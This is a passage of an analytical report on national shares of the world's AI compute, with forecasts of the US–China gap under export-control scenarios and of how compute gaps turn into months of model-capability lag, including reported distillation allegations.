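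How reassuring this is depends on the world total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will draw more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. That is a lower bound, but it suggests a total well below 370. Europe's 21 gigawatts and the 24 announced elsewhere come to 45, which is 12% of 370 gigawatts but 45% of 100. If the total were 100, America would keep its majority only if China had less than 5%. All 45 gigawatts are unlikely to be built in that case, because a shortage severe enough to hold the world to 100 would delay foreign projects as well. But if American sites fell behind and foreign ones kept to their plans, America could lose its majority even if nothing changed in China.

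### Power and public opposition in the United States

The 257 gigawatts left for America in 2031 would equal about a fifth of the country's present generating capacity of roughly 1,250 gigawatts. America added only about 50 gigawatts of round-the-clock capacity between 2000 and 2023, by one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Growth has since sped up, but power sources that joined the grid in 2023 had waited five years on average, up from less than two in the early 2000s.

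Equipment is also scarce. Large transformers, which change the voltage of the current, now take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five, compared with one before the pandemic. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, as they intend to do at about 30% of planned American data centres. Carnegie estimates that this cuts the time to first operation from 30 months to 18. But large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to deliver, and GE Vernova, which makes them, has sold out through 2028. On-site power also becomes hard to manage once a campus needs gigawatts.

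The Abilene site shows that America can build data centres quickly, but also that plans slip. Its first phase was running in little more than a year. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that full power for the site's 1.2 gigawatts, due in March 2026, may not come until mid-2027. It also reports that operational and financial problems ended a plan to add nearly another gigawatt. Carnegie's estimate implies a loss of about $6.5 billion if all 1.2 gigawatts had opened a year late. The actual loss must be smaller because part of the site is already running.

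Industry leaders disagree about whether the main shortage is of power or chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said it is power. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that it was chips, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Both can be true in different places. If chips are scarce worldwide and an American data centre has no power, its chips can go to a finished one in Norway or Abu Dhabi. This leaves the world's total compute unchanged but reduces America's share.

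Voters may slow construction further. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note on the future of the controls, describes the Democrats' victory in Congress that day as coming amid the same growing backlash.

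A developer blocked by a local ban usually tries another US county before going abroad. American developers have built quickly partly because they can choose among 50 states and thousands of local governments. That choice is shrinking, with proposals to block construction even in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which used to welcome it. The American share hasn't visibly fallen so far, since the US reportedly took 78% of the compute added worldwide in the first half of 2026. But a site blocked in November 2026 wouldn't have opened until about 2028, so the effect would show up late.

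Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so the grid has spare capacity for data centres that can be flexible about when they use power. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate another 110 gigawatts of data centres if those centres cut their demand 1% of the time. Texas already connects power plants before all the grid upgrades are finished and tells them to cut output when lines are full. Connecting a plant there takes two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

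### Dependence on Taiwan

Wherever a company builds a data centre, its chips will probably come from Taiwan. The island makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to a Bloomberg Economics analysis in Insurance Journal (2026). Bloomberg estimates that a war between America and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year. The dependence is even greater for AI chips, because nearly all of them are also packaged there. TSMC's plants in Arizona can make logic dies, but these are of little use for AI without packaging and memory.

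Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in the supply of chips, because it makes so many phones, computers and other products that need them. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to follow chips into the goods that contain them. The estimate measures damage to the whole economy, so we can't infer from it which country's AI industry would suffer more.

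Counting AI compute alone, a war over Taiwan might well cut America's new supply more than China's. America buys most of TSMC's AI chips, while Huawei's now come from SMIC in mainland China. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a war would disrupt chip production less in China than in Taiwan, unless America bombed China's factories. It also argues that America could still keep its lead, because American chip sales to China would almost certainly stop, smuggling would become harder and TSMC's Arizona factory would keep running.

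The installed base supports this view. At the end of 2025 America had about 16 million H100e on its soil and China about 2.2 million. If America added nothing more and Chinese companies kept making 1.1 million H100e a year, their estimated output for 2026, China would catch up after:

(16 − 2.2) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 12.5 years

The real time would be shorter because Chinese output would grow, and American chips would age and fail in the meantime. But losing Taiwan would at first roughly freeze national shares. The loss would hurt most if American companies were counting on rapid growth to stay ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Washington should use this dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for the island's stability, both at home and in Beijing.

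### Caps or exports

Supporters of caps like those in the diffusion rule judge success by where the machines are, and they fear that the Gulf could become for data centres what Taiwan is for chips. Supporters of exports judge it by whose technology the world uses, so they see a cap that sends the Saudis to Huawei as a loss.

Open exports and caps both have the drawbacks their critics describe. While chips are scarce, a chip sent to Riyadh is unavailable to a data centre in Ohio, so open exports lower the share of compute located in America. Caps preserve that share, but they give buyers a reason to look for another supplier and offend allies whose cooperation Washington needs on chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group finds that in the debate over sales to China, each camp also gives too little weight to the drawbacks of its own policy. When BIS announced its tightest rule in years, it said it wants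 the whole world to adopt American technology.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a third policy, which would give democracies easier access to chips under terms negotiated with them. Success would then mean that most compute is in democratic countries, which include Norway but not the UAE. That is difficult because, in their own model, the UAE builds data centres faster than any other country outside America. Phillips-Robins advised President Biden's commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, when the department wrote the diffusion rule.

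The case against caps depends on China having chips to offer, and it doesn't yet have enough for large projects. At Abilene's density, a one-gigawatt campus holds about 500,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.25 million H100e. Huawei's entire 2026 output is about 880,000 H100e, which isn't enough to meet demand in China. A buyer would also get well under half the compute from each megawatt with Chinese chips, since Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, compared with 0.8 at Abilene.

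Huawei could supply small buyers more easily than large campuses. A government that wants a national system for its ministries might need 10,000 Ascend 950s, less than 1% of Huawei's production, and Beijing could decide that the influence was worth giving up those chips. Under caps, America would therefore lose some small customers long before it lost a Gulf campus. If Huawei reaches the 12 to 18 million H100e that Epoch AI considers possible in its optimistic case for 2030, it could supply large campuses too, and a cap that looked safe in 2026 would become much riskier.

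## How the American share changes over time, and forecasts to 2030

Chips already in service mostly stay where they are, so a change in where new data centres are built takes time to alter the American share of the world's AI compute. The delay is currently short because compute is growing so fast. At recent rates, more than half of the compute in service at the end of a year was added during that year.

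### From additions to a share

Let *s* be the American share of the installed base at the start of a year. During the year, the base grows by a factor *g*, owners retire a fraction *d* of the old chips, and America takes a fraction *f* of the additions. The surviving old chips then make up (1 − *d*) ÷ *g* of the new base and the additions make up the rest. If American owners retire chips at the same rate as everyone else:

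next year's share = *s* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *g* + *f* × (1 − (1 − *d*) ÷ *g*)

Suppose America has 75 of the world's 100 units of compute. (According to 何, Epoch AI earlier estimated that America had about 75% of leading AI capacity at the end of 2025.) If the total grows 2.5-fold in a year and nobody retires any chips, there are 150 new units. If America gets 40% of them, it has 135 of 250 units, or 54%. After another year like this, it has 285 of 625, or 46%, so it has lost its majority even though it kept all its chips.

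The same 40% does its damage much more slowly if the base grows by only 20% a year.

| American share after | *g* = 2.5, no retirement | *g* = 1.2, no retirement | *g* = 1.2, 20% retire each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54% | 69% | 63% |
| 2 years | 46% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 years | 42% | 60% | 50.4% |
| 4 years | 41% | 57% | 47% |
| 7 years | 40% | 49.8% | 42% |

With slow growth, the American majority lasts until the seventh year, or until the fourth if owners retire a fifth of their chips each year. Retirement speeds up the decline because owners have to replace the old chips, and America gets only 40% of the replacements too.

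In every column the share moves towards 40%, the American fraction of additions. Writing *w* for (1 − *d*) ÷ *g*, the share after *n* years is:

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × *w*ⁿ

The starting share matters less each year because it appears only in the second term, which keeps shrinking. America will keep its majority if it keeps taking more than half of additions, but if it keeps taking less than half, it will eventually lose that majority, even from a start of 90%.

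### How fast the world's compute is growing

Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies first bought H100s in large numbers, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The latest Nvidia accounts that Epoch AI used, for the quarter ending in July 2026, include no sales of Rubin chips, although Nvidia had begun shipping them.

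These are growth rates for additions, whereas *g* is the growth of the whole installed base. The two tend to converge if additions keep growing at a steady rate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the base has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge. Li found 2.6-fold growth for the latest year, which is close to the growth of additions.

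At 2.6-fold, the world's stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 would reach 57 million at the end of 2026, an addition of 35 million. This fits the production estimates fairly well, since Nvidia's expected output alone is 23 million. It also shows how young the installed base is:

35 ÷ 57 ≈ 61%

Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. With growth of 2.6-fold a year, their share would be about 85%, so the retirement of old chips matters little at present. Nvidia's total compute grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019, and Epoch AI found that its older chip generations tend to provide less than half of that total about four years after their introduction. This is mostly because newer chips are added, not because old ones are scrapped.

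The supply of new compute can also jump within a few months. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled the compute it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. A country that fills its new data centers just before such a shift gets less compute for its money than if it had filled them just after.

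The share would change even faster if we measured it by capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year on Li's index. If America again started at 75% and took 40% of additions, its share would fall to 48% in a year. Nobody has published national shares on this index, so the actual starting share is unknown.

If America starts with the customs-based share of 72% and the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold, America would lose its majority only if it received about 36% or less of the added compute.

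| America loses its majority within | If its fraction of additions stays below |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 36% |
| 2 years | 46% |
| 3 years | 49% |

If America kept taking 78% of new AI compute, as it reportedly did in the first half of 2026, its share of the total would rise to about 76% in a year and then level off near 78%. To lose its majority within two years, its share of new compute would have to fall below half almost immediately. Data centres take about two years to build, so a change that large should be visible in construction plans before it affects the total. The American majority looks quite safe until 2028, but whether America has one in 2032 depends largely on data centres that nobody has started to build.

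Slower growth in AI compute would help whichever country was ahead when the slowdown began. If demand for AI fell and the installed base grew by only 20% a year, most of the base would be old chips and the American share would change slowly. An American majority would last for some years even if most new data centres were built elsewhere. Supporters of the controls seldom mention this, perhaps because such slow growth would also suggest that AI compute had become less important.

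### When China would catch up, and why the majority could end first

Let *R* be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and let *r* be the factor by which Chinese compute outgrows American compute each year. After *t* years the ratio is *R* ÷ *r*ᵗ. China reaches parity when this equals one, so:

*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *r*

The customs figures give a starting ratio of 72 to 10, or 7.2. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage at nine to one. The table shows the time to parity from both starting points, and the time until all other countries combined, including China, have as much compute as America. Those countries start with 28% against America's 72%.

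| Others outgrow America each year by | American majority ends after | Parity with China, from 7.2 to 1 | Parity with China, from 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 years | 20.7 years | 23.1 years |
| 20% | 5.2 years | 10.8 years | 12.1 years |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 4.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 100% | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |

Raising the disputed starting ratio from 7.2 to 9 adds about 11% to the time China would need to catch up, while doubling China's growth advantage from 10% to 20% cuts that time almost in half. The disputed number of chips smuggled into China therefore matters less for a forecast than how quickly China's supply is growing.

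America also loses its majority in less than half the time China takes to reach parity, and this can happen without China gaining on America at all. Suppose China only keeps pace with America, while the remaining countries, which now have 18% of the world's AI compute, outgrow America by 20% a year. America would lose its majority in the seventh year, when it would still have more than seven times as much compute as China. Stricter controls on China might speed this up a little if chips refused to Chinese buyers went to the Gulf or Europe instead of America.

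The formula for parity gives an answer only if *r* is greater than one, and on domestic chips alone it isn't. If America takes 78% of the additions in 2026, it gains about 27 million H100e. To keep the gap from widening, China would need:

27 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 3.8 million H100e

Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million. The rest would have to come from licensed sales, smuggling and rentals, and Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling in 2025 was only about half a million. Because China starts from so little, its production can grow much faster than America's supply for several years while China still falls further behind in total.

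### Rhodium's four outcomes

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published the most recent public forecast of the gap. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, so chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States would presumably count on both sides.

In its first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach to China. Chinese companies can still rent American AI compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce strict controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Each scenario has one version in which China struggles to expand its own chip production and one in which it succeeds.

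| US policy | US–China gap in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The gap in 2027 depends mostly on American policy. China can't equip and fill many new factories in a year, so its companies' compute by then will depend mostly on their access to foreign chips. Rhodium finds that strict enforcement would double the gap, from six times to 12 times. The share formula gives a similar result. If Chinese companies got only their 1.1 million domestic H100e out of 35 million new ones, the gap would grow from 7.2 times to about 13 times in one year.

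Rhodium calls Chinese production the dominant variable towards 2030 under strict enforcement, where it moves the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 17 to 5. Production seems to matter much less under the transactional policy, where it moves the ratio only from 5 to 3, but partly because the gap is expressed as a ratio. The table below instead gives Chinese compute as a percentage of American compute.

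| US policy | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 20% | 33% |
| Strict enforcement | 6% | 20% |

Strong production adds about 14 percentage points under either policy, and the transactional policy adds about the same whether production is weak or strong. Rhodium's ratios are rounded, so the match is probably not this exact. The pattern still makes sense because Chinese companies' total compute is roughly what they make plus what they get from abroad. On these figures, Washington's choice of policy matters about as much in 2030 as the success of Chinese factories.

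Whether controls defeat themselves depends on what makes Chinese production succeed. If strict enforcement does, as Jensen Huang's argument implies, the choice is between two of the four outcomes, strict enforcement with strong Chinese production and the transactional policy with weak Chinese production. Both end with a fivefold gap in 2030, although strict enforcement gives America a much wider gap before then. If Chinese production succeeds or fails for other reasons, strict enforcement leaves the gap 1.7 to 3.4 times as wide as it would otherwise be. The second reading is more plausible for 2030, because tools and memory still limit Chinese output more than demand does.

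Rhodium expects that fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence within the White House will keep Washington from committing fully to either policy, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. It also argues that neither policy can work coherently unless the US government first stops smuggling and unregulated rentals. Otherwise Chinese companies would have little reason to use the American cloud companies that the transactional policy depends on.

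None of the four outcomes determines whether America keeps a majority of the world's compute, because that also depends on how much other countries have. If America had exactly half, a threefold lead over China would leave China with 17% and other countries with 33%. A 17-fold lead would leave China with 3% and other countries with 47%. Under the strictest outcome, other countries could therefore hold a larger share before America lost its majority, but America could still lose it.

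### How chip sales change the gap

IFP's earlier projection for 2026 varies far more with policy. IFP estimated that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China that year. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its Blackwell chips, the ratio would be less than 4. In the most aggressive export scenario, where other American companies also sold China comparable chips, China would obtain 1.1 times as much as the United States.

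IFP also found that the B30A's weaker specifications would do little to hinder Chinese developers. For the same processing performance and memory bandwidth, a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than one of Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

IFP's ratios describe a single year's additions, not the gap in total compute. The next table uses the share formula to convert them into shares of total compute, starting from 72% for America and 10% for China. It assumes 2.6-fold growth, with other countries taking 14% of additions in every case.

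| Case | New American compute ÷ new Chinese compute | Total gap after one year | American share after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 31 | 14 times | 79% |
| B30A sales | 4 | 4.9 times | 70% |
| Most aggressive sales | 0.9 | 1.7 times | 53% |

The stock of existing chips softens the effect in the first year, but in the most aggressive case the gap still narrows from 7.2 to 1.7 that year because new chips outnumber old ones. Assuming the world's chip supply is fixed, almost all of China's gain would come at America's expense. America would keep a narrow majority but lose most of its lead over China.

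Events have so far stayed much closer to the first case, since Nvidia has delivered few H200s to China. With 27 million new H100e in America and 1.1 million from Chinese designers, the ratio for 2026 would be about 25. If as many chips are smuggled into China as in 2025, it would fall to about 17, and rentals would lower it further. IFP's estimate of 31 would be reasonable if there were no smuggling.

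### AI 2027's forecast against events

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might overtake people within a few years. In the scenario, China stays three to six months behind America through 2028, mainly because it has less compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a post by the same authors, estimates each country's share of AI compute in 2024 and predicts that the shares will stay about the same through 2027, so they can be compared with Epoch AI's customs-based figures.

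| Share of world AI compute | AI Futures Project, 2024 to 2027 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 72% |
| China | 15% | 10% |
| Other countries | 10% | 18% |
| US ÷ China | 5 | 7.2 |

The forecast of America's share has held up well. The forecast for China was too high, at least when compute is counted by location, and the forecast for the rest of the world was only a little over half of its actual share. These errors nearly cancel out in the American figure. The forecast was also right that China would not close the gap quickly despite smuggling and a growing domestic industry.

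Part of the difference comes from the data. The post cites a survey that agreed with its split. That survey was apparently *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which left out most of the world's compute. Some of the difference also comes from definitions, since counting all the compute Chinese companies can use raises China's share to about 12%.

The authors had a simple reason for expecting a stable gap. By their estimate, Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and the controls made each unit of compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together these imply a gap in new compute of:

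4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times

That is a little wider than the initial fivefold gap, so the formula predicts that the total gap would slowly widen, as it seems to have done. The method is crude, but it had the advantage of looking at additions.

AI 2027 also predicted that China would start gathering its compute into one national project in 2026, and that the project would hold 10% of the world's total by 2027. There is little public sign of this so far. A tenth of the world's compute in August 2026 would have been roughly 4 million H100e, and Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest known AI sites in China, had about 81,000. That doesn't rule out a national project, which could use many sites. But the whole country has only about 10% of the world's compute, so China would have to take nearly every AI chip from its companies to reach the forecast.

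The AI Futures Project's longer forecast already looks too favourable to China. The project thought that, with mediocre enforcement, America's lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If we take this to mean parity in compute, China would have to close a 7.2-fold gap in the four years after 2026, which means its compute relative to America's would have to grow by about 64% a year. Even Rhodium's most favourable outcome for China leaves America with three times as much compute as China. With strong enforcement, the AI Futures Project expected America to keep a strong lead to 2035 and beyond.

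### Beyond 2030

The table extends Rhodium's four outcomes for another decade or two by assuming that the gap keeps changing after 2030 at its average rate for 2027 to 2030. Rhodium makes no such forecast.

| Outcome | Change in the gap, 2027 to 2030 | Parity if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional, strong Chinese production | 7 to 3 | About 2034 |
| Strict enforcement, strong Chinese production | 12 to 5 | 2035 or 2036 |
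| Transactional, weak Chinese production | 7 to 5 | About 2044 |
| Strict enforcement, weak Chinese production | 12 to 17 | Never |

Depending on which plausible outcome holds in 2030, parity could thus come within four years, within 14 years or never. Small forecasting errors also compound. If a forecast gets China's growth relative to America's wrong by 10% a year, its ratio of the two countries' compute will be off by a factor of 1.3 after three years and 6.7 after 20.

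The problem is worse for the American majority, because today's share is almost no guide to the distant future. If the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips in service now will make up about 1% of it in five years. The American share in 2040 will depend on who gets the chips built in the late 2030s, so any forecast of it amounts to an assumption about *f* in those years. Nobody has a measured value for that. It depends on whether China has its own EUV machines, where companies can get electricity, and what successive American presidents and allied governments allow.

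Growth of 2.5-fold a year can't continue for that long either. Ten years of it would multiply the world's compute by about 9,500. Europe 2031 puts the power of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, the data centres would need about 29,000 gigawatts by 2036, roughly eight times the electricity the world now generates. Growth will have to slow, and anyone forecasting the American share in 2040 would need to estimate when, by how much and who would be ahead at the time.

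But a slowdown wouldn't secure an American majority for decades. If total compute grew 20% a year and a fifth of existing chips retired each year, a country that started with 72% of the total and took 48% of additions would lose its majority in the seventh year. To keep its majority for 20 years, it would have to take about half of all new compute in the later years, because the chips that gave it the lead would have retired long before.

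Researchers who look further ahead tend to use scenarios instead. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium report from August, presents 2035 as a "thought experiment" with both winning and losing outcomes. It rates the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but China as ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials. Chips are China's main constraint today. If China overcame its chip shortage in the 2030s, its strengths in energy and materials would matter much more, and growth rates measured during the shortage would not reliably predict later growth.

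## Whether a compute majority keeps an AI lead

A country's share of AI compute shows how much it can put into AI, but not how good its models will be. The United States has about seven times as much compute on its soil as China does. Yet since 2023 the best Chinese models have, on average, been only about seven months behind the best American ones, partly because a model of any given quality gets cheaper to train every year.

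### Two effects of better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, through better model designs, cleaner data and faster training code. These gains in algorithmic efficiency help followers, who can use a smaller cluster to train a model that once needed a huge one. The gains also help whoever has the most compute, because using the same methods on a larger cluster can produce a model that nobody else can train.

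Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, and a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the leader trains a model that takes everything it has, the follower has to wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold:

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The threefold rate is an assumption chosen for illustration. The example also assumes that the follower learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does, that both use the same fraction of their compute for their largest training run, and that the follower never gets more chips.

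The last assumption is clearly wrong at the moment. If compute in both countries grows by a factor *g* each year while the requirement falls by a factor *a*, a follower facing a compute ratio of *R* lags by:

ln *R* ÷ ln (*a* × *g*)

With 2.5-fold growth, the tenfold gap amounts to a lag of about 14 months instead of 25. The follower still doesn't catch up, because the leader advances another 14 months in that time.

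| American compute ÷ Chinese compute | Lag if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Lag if compute grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 10 months | 15 months |
| 7.2 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 14 months | 22 months |
| 17 | 17 months | 27 months |

The lag grows much more slowly than the compute ratio. At recent growth rates, doubling the ratio adds only about four months to the lag. Rhodium's two outcomes for 2030 under strict enforcement are a fivefold gap and a 17-fold gap, and by this formula their lags differ by only seven months.

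Some improvements favour whoever has the most compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves more compute the larger the training run. Finding such methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test whether an idea still works at scale. AI developers spend more on experiments than on anything else.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

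Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been 4 to 14 months behind.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It calculated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from which questions each model answered correctly. The best American model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a typical task. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The eight-month estimate is more believable, even though CAISI is not a neutral judge of a Chinese rival, because it committed to its tests in advance and used some that developers had never seen.

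The gap looked smaller in July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as resetting the race overnight. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 asked *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) and found that the answer depended heavily on the measure.

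| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek reported | About 2 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, as estimated by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, mostly coding and tasks for AI agents | 1.2–1.6 |

A later comparison of ECI scores gives a similar result for Kimi K3. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress.

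All these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. If American progress is speeding up, China will need longer than that to match today's best American model. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between December 2026 and March 2027, nine to 11 months after its release to selected partners in April. Developers also use their best models internally before releasing them, so comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead.

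Chinese models are weaker in some fields than the averages suggest. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models with published weights, several of them Chinese, trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

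By December the American lead had apparently widened again. Qi (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. At least part of the change came from the tests, because the same Kimi model fell from fourth place to twelfth after Artificial Analysis switched to harder ones in late October. The new tests may well be better, since they include more unpublished questions and long software projects.

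Months are a more useful measure of the gap between US and Chinese AI models than percentages, because a percentage mostly reflects how hard the test is. Two good models will both score well on an easy test. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%, but the gap on the December index is 28%.

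### Why the gap is smaller than the compute ratio implies

By the formula above, a sevenfold gap in compute should put China about a year behind, but the measured lag has mostly been between four and eight months. A seven-month lag would imply only about a threefold gap, so Chinese developers seem to get two or three times as much from their compute as the formula implies. This estimate is rough because it depends on the assumed threefold rate. Distillation, published models and methods, rented American chips, and China's own research could each explain part of the difference.

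**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Instead of paying for years of trial and error, a developer can have an American model solve a few million problems and train its own model on the solutions. Epoch AI looked at smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 72%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and a several-fold saving would be enough to explain the whole discrepancy.

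It's much less certain how much distillation Chinese developers have done. SCSP collects Anthropic's allegations, which cover at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody has independently verified the allegations.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million |
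| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

These exchange counts are poor evidence that distillation determines which Chinese models are good. DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges by far, yet in April CAISI rated its V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may have copied other American models, though, or Anthropic may have missed most of what it did.

The timing doesn't fit neatly either. On SCSP's chart, the ECI gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. The alleged Alibaba campaign, the largest of the four, ran from April to June 2026. SCSP warns that the narrowing doesn't establish what caused it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for the allegations. A copied model might well be weak where the original refuses to answer, but a model trained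 less on hacking would also do poorly.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from the best models are not the main driver of Chinese progress, although they give a new model a good start at reasoning. Epoch AI partly agrees, because a model usually learns to reason across many kinds of task through its own large-scale trial and error, which the developer still has to pay for.

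**Published models and methods** help Chinese developers, though they help everyone else too. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, some with much less compute. Knowing that a method works helps developers avoid many failed experiments. Chinese developers also build on one another's published weights. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, by aiproem, reports plausible hearsay from people in the industry that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap with further training.

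The export controls may have encouraged this openness. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers increased their copying and adapting of open language-model code far more than American developers did. This is a correlation, and DeepSeek's success could have had a similar effect. American companies also benefit from the openness. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. So open publication probably helps Chinese companies keep up with each other more than it helps them catch up with America.

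**Rented American chips** are the best-supported explanation, at least for particular models. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute from data centres outside China, and that this compute was vital to training Kimi K3. But rented chips can't explain much of the discrepancy, because some estimates already count them. If Chinese companies can use 12% of the world's compute and America has 72%, the ratio is six and the expected lag is still about 11 months.

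**Chinese research** is the hardest to measure. DeepSeek has published influential methods that reduce memory use and the compute needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Its V4 Pro model cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute after the 2022 controls. Epoch AI doubts that this gives China an edge, since American companies have more compute for experiments, pay higher salaries and can read the same papers.

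Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes the closeness of Chinese and American models to Chinese talent, evasion of the chip controls and distillation, and argues that stopping the last two could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells the models that Chinese developers allegedly copied. The 12-month figure is still reasonable, because a tenfold compute gap would give a lead of about 14 months if Chinese developers had no shortcuts. A 24-month lead would require a 56-fold gap at recent growth rates.

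### The 2026 measures against distillation

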